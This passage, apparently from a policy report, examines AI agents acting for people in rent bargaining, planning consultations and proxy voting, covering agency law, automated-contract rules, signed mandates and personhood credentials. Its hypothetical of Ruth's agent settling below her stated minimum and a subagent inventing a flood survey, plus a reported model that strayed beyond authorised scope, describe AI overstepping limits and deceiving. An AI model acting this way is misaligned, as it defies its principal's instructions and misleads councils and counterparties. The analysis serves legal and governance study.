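If everybody did the same, most of the advantage would disappear. Suppose one of five tenants tells her agent to stop cooperating and gains 3 points, while each of the others loses 0.75. If all five do it, each gains 3 and loses 4 × 0.75 = 3. They end up with the same budget as before, but the discussion is more unpleasant. Yet any tenant whose agent went back to cooperating alone would lose 3 points.

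Numbers are different because if every agent gives accurate figures for what its principal wants, the writer has better information, which may help everyone. Exaggerated numbers did worse than accurate ones in the first experiment and no better in the second, so for now people have little reason to exaggerate. That could change if the writer just averaged the figures, since anyone could then move the result by naming an extreme one. Learning can't equalise speaking order, because only one agent can speak last.

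### Publicly funded agents

Krier suggests that governments or charities provide basic agents for people on low incomes, much as public defenders represent defendants who can't afford a lawyer. People could instead receive vouchers, as parents do for schools in Sweden, or an allowance of computing power to spend as they liked. He would be generous where democratic decisions, healthcare or education are at stake, but would not subsidise arguments about parking or lawn ornaments. Joan's rent falls somewhere in between. He observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and expects the expense of these subsidies to shrink as agents get cheaper.

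A public agent wouldn't have to be the best available to prevent the worst losses. In Liang and Xu's experiment, moving from the weakest models to the middle group almost eliminated loss-making contracts. But a guaranteed minimum doesn't limit what the landlord can spend, so some difference in quality would remain. An allowance of computing power would help little if extra reasoning doesn't improve the terms.

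Public funding also doesn't change people's bargaining positions. A defendant in jail has a reason to accept a quick plea bargain no matter how good his public defender is, and Joan has a reason to sign before her lease ends.

Another proposal would use credentials to match agents only with others of similar ability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses it alongside basic public agents and says an easy solution to the problem is unlikely. Where people can choose whom to deal with, matching would remove the gap between models, but Joan can't choose, because her flat has only one landlord. Matching also wouldn't make weak agents safe, since the weakest models lost money for their principals even when they negotiated with copies of themselves.

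### Equal time to speak

For discussions, Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets, which might let each agent speak up to ten times, whenever it chooses. Nobody has tested this yet. A limit on total words would remove the advantage of long messages. But if speaking late helps, agents will save their turns for the end, and little may be said before then. A random order in each round would avoid this, and no agent would benefit from its place in the order in the long run.

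Neither rule would address uncooperative agents or better models. A word limit might even favour the better model if it can make a stronger case in 50 words. The chair could ask each agent for its principal's preferred budget before the discussion and give every answer to the writer. An agent would then gain less by refusing to compromise, because the writer would already know what the quieter members wanted.

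### Bargaining together

Pooling can change people's positions as well as their agents. One empty flat costs the landlord £1,200 a month, which he can probably afford. If 40 tenants threaten to leave together, he risks losing £48,000 a month and may be unable to pay his mortgage. Suppose this lowers his discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 while the tenants' stays at 0.8. Even if he makes the first offer, his share falls from 71 per cent to

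(1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.45

or 45 per cent, and each tenant's increase falls from £43 to £27. The tenants can also share the cost of one excellent agent. At £5 each, they would have £200 to spend on it.

All this depends on the tenants staying together. The landlord can offer a few of them a better deal for signing early, which leaves the others with less leverage. The tenants also have to agree on what to ask for, which again gives them reasons to exaggerate. If the deal needs everyone's consent, any one of them can also hold out for more. Landlords can bargain together too, unless competition law prevents it.

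The law could improve Joan's position without any of this organising, by keeping the old rent in force until both sides agreed on a new one and preventing the landlord from evicting her in the meantime. Delay would then cost only the landlord money, so Joan's agent could refuse a bad offer and wait, even if it were the weaker negotiator. Landlords would probably respond by asking for more at the start of a tenancy, when a new tenant has no old rent to fall back on.

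## Who answers for what a representative does

Joan's agent can hold out for better terms only if it follows its instructions. Suppose another agent doesn't. Ruth, the homeowner who would lose £12,000 if the developer built its flats, sends an agent to object in the council's planning consultation and to negotiate compensation for her lost light. She tells it to accept no less than £12,000. Her agent asks a second agent, a drainage specialist, for help with the objection. The specialist invents a survey showing that the flats would flood Ruth's basement, and Ruth's agent cites it to the council. The council postpones its decision for a month, which costs the developer £8,000 in interest. Meanwhile, the developer offers Ruth £9,000. Her agent accepts because it expects the council to approve the flats anyway, which would leave her with nothing.

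In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a leading model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

Ruth now wants to cancel the settlement, and the developer wants its £8,000 back.

### What Ruth authorised

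The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, distinguishes two kinds of authority. The first, actual authority, is what the principal has really given. *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, suggests that a user's command or settings might be evidence of express authority, and that a user might give implied authority by repeatedly letting an agent do something without stepping in. Ruth's agent had express authority to object and to bargain, but her minimum ruled out settling for £9,000. If she had let it accept several payments below her minimum last year, the developer would have a better case for implied authority.

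Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led the other side to believe. If Ruth registered her agent on the developer's website as authorised to settle, the £9,000 deal probably binds her, because the developer had no way of knowing about her minimum. If the agent only told the developer by email that it spoke for her, she has a good chance of escaping the deal, because an agent can't create its own authority by claiming it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the same distinction to a customer service chatbot that gave out an invalid discount code. The bot had no actual authority to offer the discount, but the business had presented it to customers as an official channel.

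Ruth wants to hide her minimum from the developer, for the same reason that Joan hides her £60. But a limit that the developer can't see doesn't protect her if her agent ignores it. She could avoid the problem by announcing a different kind of limit that reveals nothing about her price, for example that no settlement counts until she has confirmed it herself.

She also has to act quickly once she finds out. If she knows what happened and keeps the £9,000, a court may treat her as having approved the deal, which lawyers call ratification.

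### An agent that nobody can sue

Legally, Ruth's software probably isn't an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) notes that under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, an agent must be a person, which can include a company or a government. Indian law also defines an agent as a person, according to LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the general view that AI is a "mere instrumentality" of whoever uses it, and that the user is responsible for what it does.

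Courts can still use the ideas of actual and apparent authority, but the comparison with a human agent fails when somebody has to pay. If a human solicitor had accepted £9,000 against Ruth's instructions, the deal might still bind her, but she could sue him for the missing £3,000, and his insurer would probably pay. If the deal didn't bind her, the developer could sue him for claiming an authority he lacked. When the agent is software, neither Ruth nor the developer can sue it. Ruth can try suing its provider, but the terms of service may well exclude her claim.

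The second agent makes this worse. Kolt explains that a human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when he can't reach her. He then answers to her for what the subagent does. Ruth's agent could consult the drainage specialist in a second without asking anyone, and it can't answer for the specialist's actions or its own.

Penalties don't help much either, since software has no income to lose. Kolt warns that training an agent to protect its own budget could backfire by giving it a reason to put that budget before Ruth's interests. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty, and fining an agent doesn't improve its abilities.

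Desai (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that software engineering can address several of these concerns in ways that are arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on human agents. In Ruth's case, a separate program could store her minimum and block the agent from accepting anything below it. A solicitor who ignores his client's limit can be sued afterwards, whereas this agent would be unable to send the acceptance. The program wouldn't catch the invented survey, though, because comparing two numbers is much easier than checking a claim about drains.

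In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) considers agency law inadequate when hidden parties influence an agent, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

### Contracts that software makes

UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, finished its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, but the text has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the two sides can agree on how to decide who an automated action is attributed to. Otherwise it is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited, which in this case is mostly Ruth.

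Article 8, which countries can leave out, gives her a possible escape. Unless the two sides have agreed otherwise, the developer can't rely on the acceptance if

- Ruth could not reasonably have expected it, and
- the developer knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

At £9,000, Ruth may meet the first condition but almost certainly fails the second, because the developer sees a neighbour accepting a plausible offer. If her agent had accepted £90 after misreading a figure, she would probably win, because the developer should have realised something was wrong. The article therefore protects people much better from absurd errors than from moderately bad deals, which are probably more common.

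UNCITRAL leaves what Ruth can claim from her provider to other law. European lawyers are working on more detailed rules. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for businesses, which the institute had not approved as of May 2026. Neither text is binding law.

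American payment law already applies to agents, sometimes to their users' disadvantage. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), if a consumer gives an agent the credentials for her bank account, the law presumes that she authorised its transfers, even those she never intended. Credit card rules also define authority broadly enough to cover many such payments, but a cardholder has some right to dispute a purchase. Someone whose agent overspends may therefore be better off if it used her credit card rather than her bank account.

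### The survey that did not exist

The Model Law covers contracts, and Ruth's objection to the council isn't a contract. The best-known decision about a false statement by software is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case from British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website said they couldn't apply after travelling. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

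Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why a customer should check one page against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt the $650.88 difference, plus interest and fees.

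The case supports the developer less than it appears to. Air Canada barely explained its argument and never produced the contract it relied on. Rivers also based the decision on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, and he found that duty in the relationship between a company and its customer. Ruth isn't selling anything to the council or the developer. The developer didn't rely on the survey either, since it was the council that postponed the decision. A court could easily conclude that the statement was Ruth's and still not make her pay the £8,000.

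Ruth's position would be worse if she had lied deliberately, but she didn't know about the survey, and her agent has no state of mind in law. UNCITRAL considered a rule for deciding what a person "knows" when software acts for them. One suggestion was to look at how the person designed the system and put it to use, but the commission left the matter to judges. If judges ask only whether Ruth knew about the survey, people will have a reason to give their agents vague goals and avoid reading the details.

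The result changes if the agent also showed the invented survey to the developer, which offered £9,000 because of it. English law lets someone cancel a contract that a false statement led them to make, so the developer could cancel the settlement. Ruth could not cancel it on that ground, because her own agent made the false statement.

### Who should pay

Two recent laws make it harder for people to blame the software. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone sued over an AI system they developed, modified or used from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still deny that they were careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. But it covers only injury, damaged property and lost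 data, so it wouldn't help Ruth recover £3,000 in lost compensation.

Her claim against the provider ought to depend on how clear her instructions were. She entered a minimum of £12,000, and the software settled for £9,000. The provider could have prevented the error far more easily than she could, and it can spread the cost. If one settlement in 10,000 fell short by £3,000, compensating every victim would cost 30p per settlement. If she had only told the agent to get a good price, she would find it much harder to show that £9,000 was the provider's mistake rather than a reasonable guess.

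The developer's £8,000 is a harder case. If Ruth had to pay it, other residents might be afraid to send agents or to object at all. But if nobody had to pay, agents could keep inventing surveys. A sensible compromise might be to hold the provider responsible for factual claims its agent presents as evidence, and Ruth responsible for those she confirmed.

### Voting by proxy

An agent that misuses a vote causes harm that money can't easily repair, so countries that let one person vote for another set strict limits. In Great Britain, a voter who will be away can appoint a proxy who is also eligible to vote in that election. A proxy can act for at most four people, only two of whom can be ordinary voters living in the country. The Netherlands allows two, and the proxy must cast their votes together with his or her own. France normally allows one, as does Belgium, which also asks for proof of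 a reason such as illness or work. India lets members of its armed forces appoint a proxy. Germany's Federal Electoral Act forbids voting through a representative, although people can vote by post. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends very strict rules for proxies and a limit on how many votes each can hold.

All these countries expect the proxy to be a human being, so a government that wanted AI proxies would have to change the law. Meanwhile, before she goes to sea, Joan could appoint a neighbour to cast her vote and have her agent tell him which candidate she prefers.

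The limits also matter because a proxy can cheat. The ballot is secret, so Joan can't check that her neighbour voted as she asked, but the limits mean he can misuse only a handful of votes. A million copies of an AI agent, each acting for one voter, would technically respect a limit of one vote per proxy, but one flaw in the model or one secret instruction from its provider could change all million votes.

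A record of each vote would let people catch such an error, but it would also let a landlord demand to see how his tenants voted, or a candidate pay only those who could prove they had supported him. Cryptographers have designed voting systems that let people check that their vote was counted without being able to prove to others how they voted. An AI proxy makes this harder, because the choice is available to the agent and possibly to its provider.

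These objections are weaker outside public elections. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, shareholders can appoint a proxy without showing that they will be away, and the proxy must follow their instructions. Shareholder votes are also usually not secret.

Under British law, a voter can also withdraw her proxy at the last minute by reaching the polling station before the proxy does and voting in person.

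### A mandate that others can check

Digital signatures could let the council and the developer reliably check what an agent may do. Ruth's phone would create a short statement with her agent's unique identifier, a list of what it may do and an end date. The phone would sign the statement with a secret key that only it holds. Anyone could then use a matching public key to confirm that the statement came from Ruth's phone and that nobody had altered it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding such permissions to the systems people already use to log in to websites.

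Ruth's signed statement might let the agent comment on the planning application and negotiate with the developer, but not accept an offer. The developer's software would check the statement, find that only Ruth can accept, and ask her. If the developer went ahead without her acceptance, it could hardly claim in court that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. The statement doesn't reveal the minimum she would accept.

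Ruth must also be able to cancel her agent's permission. Suppose she cancels it at 10:00, her agent accepts an offer at 10:01, and the developer last checked the list of cancelled permissions at 9:00. A rule could make an acceptance count only if the developer had checked the list in the previous five minutes. An agent that hires another would pass on a signed permission no wider than its own, so the drainage specialist couldn't settle Ruth's claim.

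A log would show where the survey came from. If each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, and somebody other than the provider keeps a copy, the provider can't secretly rewrite earlier entries after a dispute begins. But even a perfect log would show only that the specialist supplied the survey and that Ruth's agent repeated it. Someone would still have to find out whether a surveyor had visited the house.

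Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is supporting work on tools of this kind. In its programme thesis of February 2026, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), it imagines agents as people's "faithful representatives" and borrows Krier's example of a lorry that pays residents for its fumes. It divides an agent's work into four parts:

- turning its user's vague wishes into a precise policy,
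- negotiating a shared policy with others,
- choosing or designing a secure procedure to carry it out,
- and reporting back in a form the user can verify.

ARIA largely leaves it to the AI industry to make agents intelligent and loyal. It thinks it can make progress on secure cooperation even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. That is plausible for a limit like Ruth's, because a program that blocks low offers works whatever the agent intends. But ARIA expects to concentrate on negotiation and secure procedures, and after a dispute Ruth would most need the verifiable report.

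ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million, and its *Scaling Trust Call for Proposals* (2026) offered research teams £100,000 to £3 million each. ARIA also plans an "Arena", where agents will trade and make payments in a small economy. Agents in its challenges will get one score for completing their task and another for obeying their security policy. Some competitors will only try to make other agents break their policies, for example by talking them into revealing a secret. This would be a much better test of Ruth's agent than a demonstration in which nobody attacks it. The Arena is still a plan, and ARIA worries that such tools could help agents collude against people, or widen inequality if only some people can get them.

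### When comments cost nothing

A council could have too many agents to deal with even if every agent kept to its mandate. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, and received more than 22 million comments. *Fake Comments* (New York Attorney General's office, 2021) found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments against the rules, many in the names of real people who had not consented to their use. A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting the rules under invented names.

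Readers could still find genuine opinions, because most of the fake comments repeated the same texts. In *Filtering Out the Bots*, Singel (2018) examined about 800,000 unique comments and found that 99.7 per cent opposed the repeal. Language models make this filter useless because they can word every comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used the early model GPT-2 to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted them to the official federal website, where they made up more than half of all comments on the proposal. In a test, people did no better than guessing at telling them from human comments. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew them.

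In principle, councils judge objections by their content, not their number, so a thousand copies of one argument should count no more than one. But a planning officer still has to read them all. At five minutes each, 40 comments take her a little over three hours, and 4,000 take about nine working weeks. Ruth's survey shows that a false claim also takes much longer to check than to invent.

Honest agents could cause the same flood. If 4,000 residents each have an agent that objects to the flats, no comment is fake, but the officer still has nine weeks of reading. She could use AI to group the comments by argument and ask for evidence only when a claim might affect the decision. Charging a small fee would reduce the number of comments, but poor residents would be the first to stop sending them.

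### One agent for each person

Requiring a signature would have stopped the broadband campaign from using strangers' names, since the campaign couldn't have signed for them. But the student could still have created a new key for each of his 7.7 million invented people. To stop him, the commission would have needed proof that each comment came from a different human being.

Wladawsky-Berger, summarising the paper by Shahidi and colleagues, describes two approaches. A "walled garden" requires users to log in first, but one user can still act through many agents. Proof of personhood identifies each individual once, using biometrics or another method, and works only if many people adopt it.

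Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a more private version in *Personhood Credentials*. A trusted body, such as a government office, checks that Ruth is a real person and gives her one credential. When her agent enters the planning consultation, it proves cryptographically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The council sees the same code for Ruth throughout this consultation, so it can reject a second comment from her. In another consultation she has a different code, and nobody can connect the two.

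Such a credential shows that one person is behind the agent, but not that she lives in the area or agrees with the comment. A council would need proof of residence as well. A lobbyist could also pay 1,000 residents £10 each to use their credentials. That is far more per comment than the student spent, but the £10,000 total is small for a developer who expects to make £150,000.

The way the issuing body identifies people affects their privacy and who is excluded. An office that checks passports excludes people who don't have one. The company World scans people's irises instead, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data there for up to three months. If iris data is stolen, people can't change their irises as they would a password. If the council uses one permanent identifier for each resident instead of changing codes, it can build a record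 of each resident's opinions on every bus route and rent cap. The logs that would help Ruth in a dispute are sensitive too, because they contain her minimum price and perhaps details about her health.

Anonymity also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If the council knows Ruth only by a code, the developer can't sue her over the invented survey. An independent body could keep the record of which code belongs to whom and reveal a name only on a court's order, although residents would then have to trust that body and its security. For an ordinary comment, a council could accept an anonymous proof of personhood and treat unsupported statements with caution. A developer settling a claim with Ruth needs her legal name anyway, and her own signature on the final offer.
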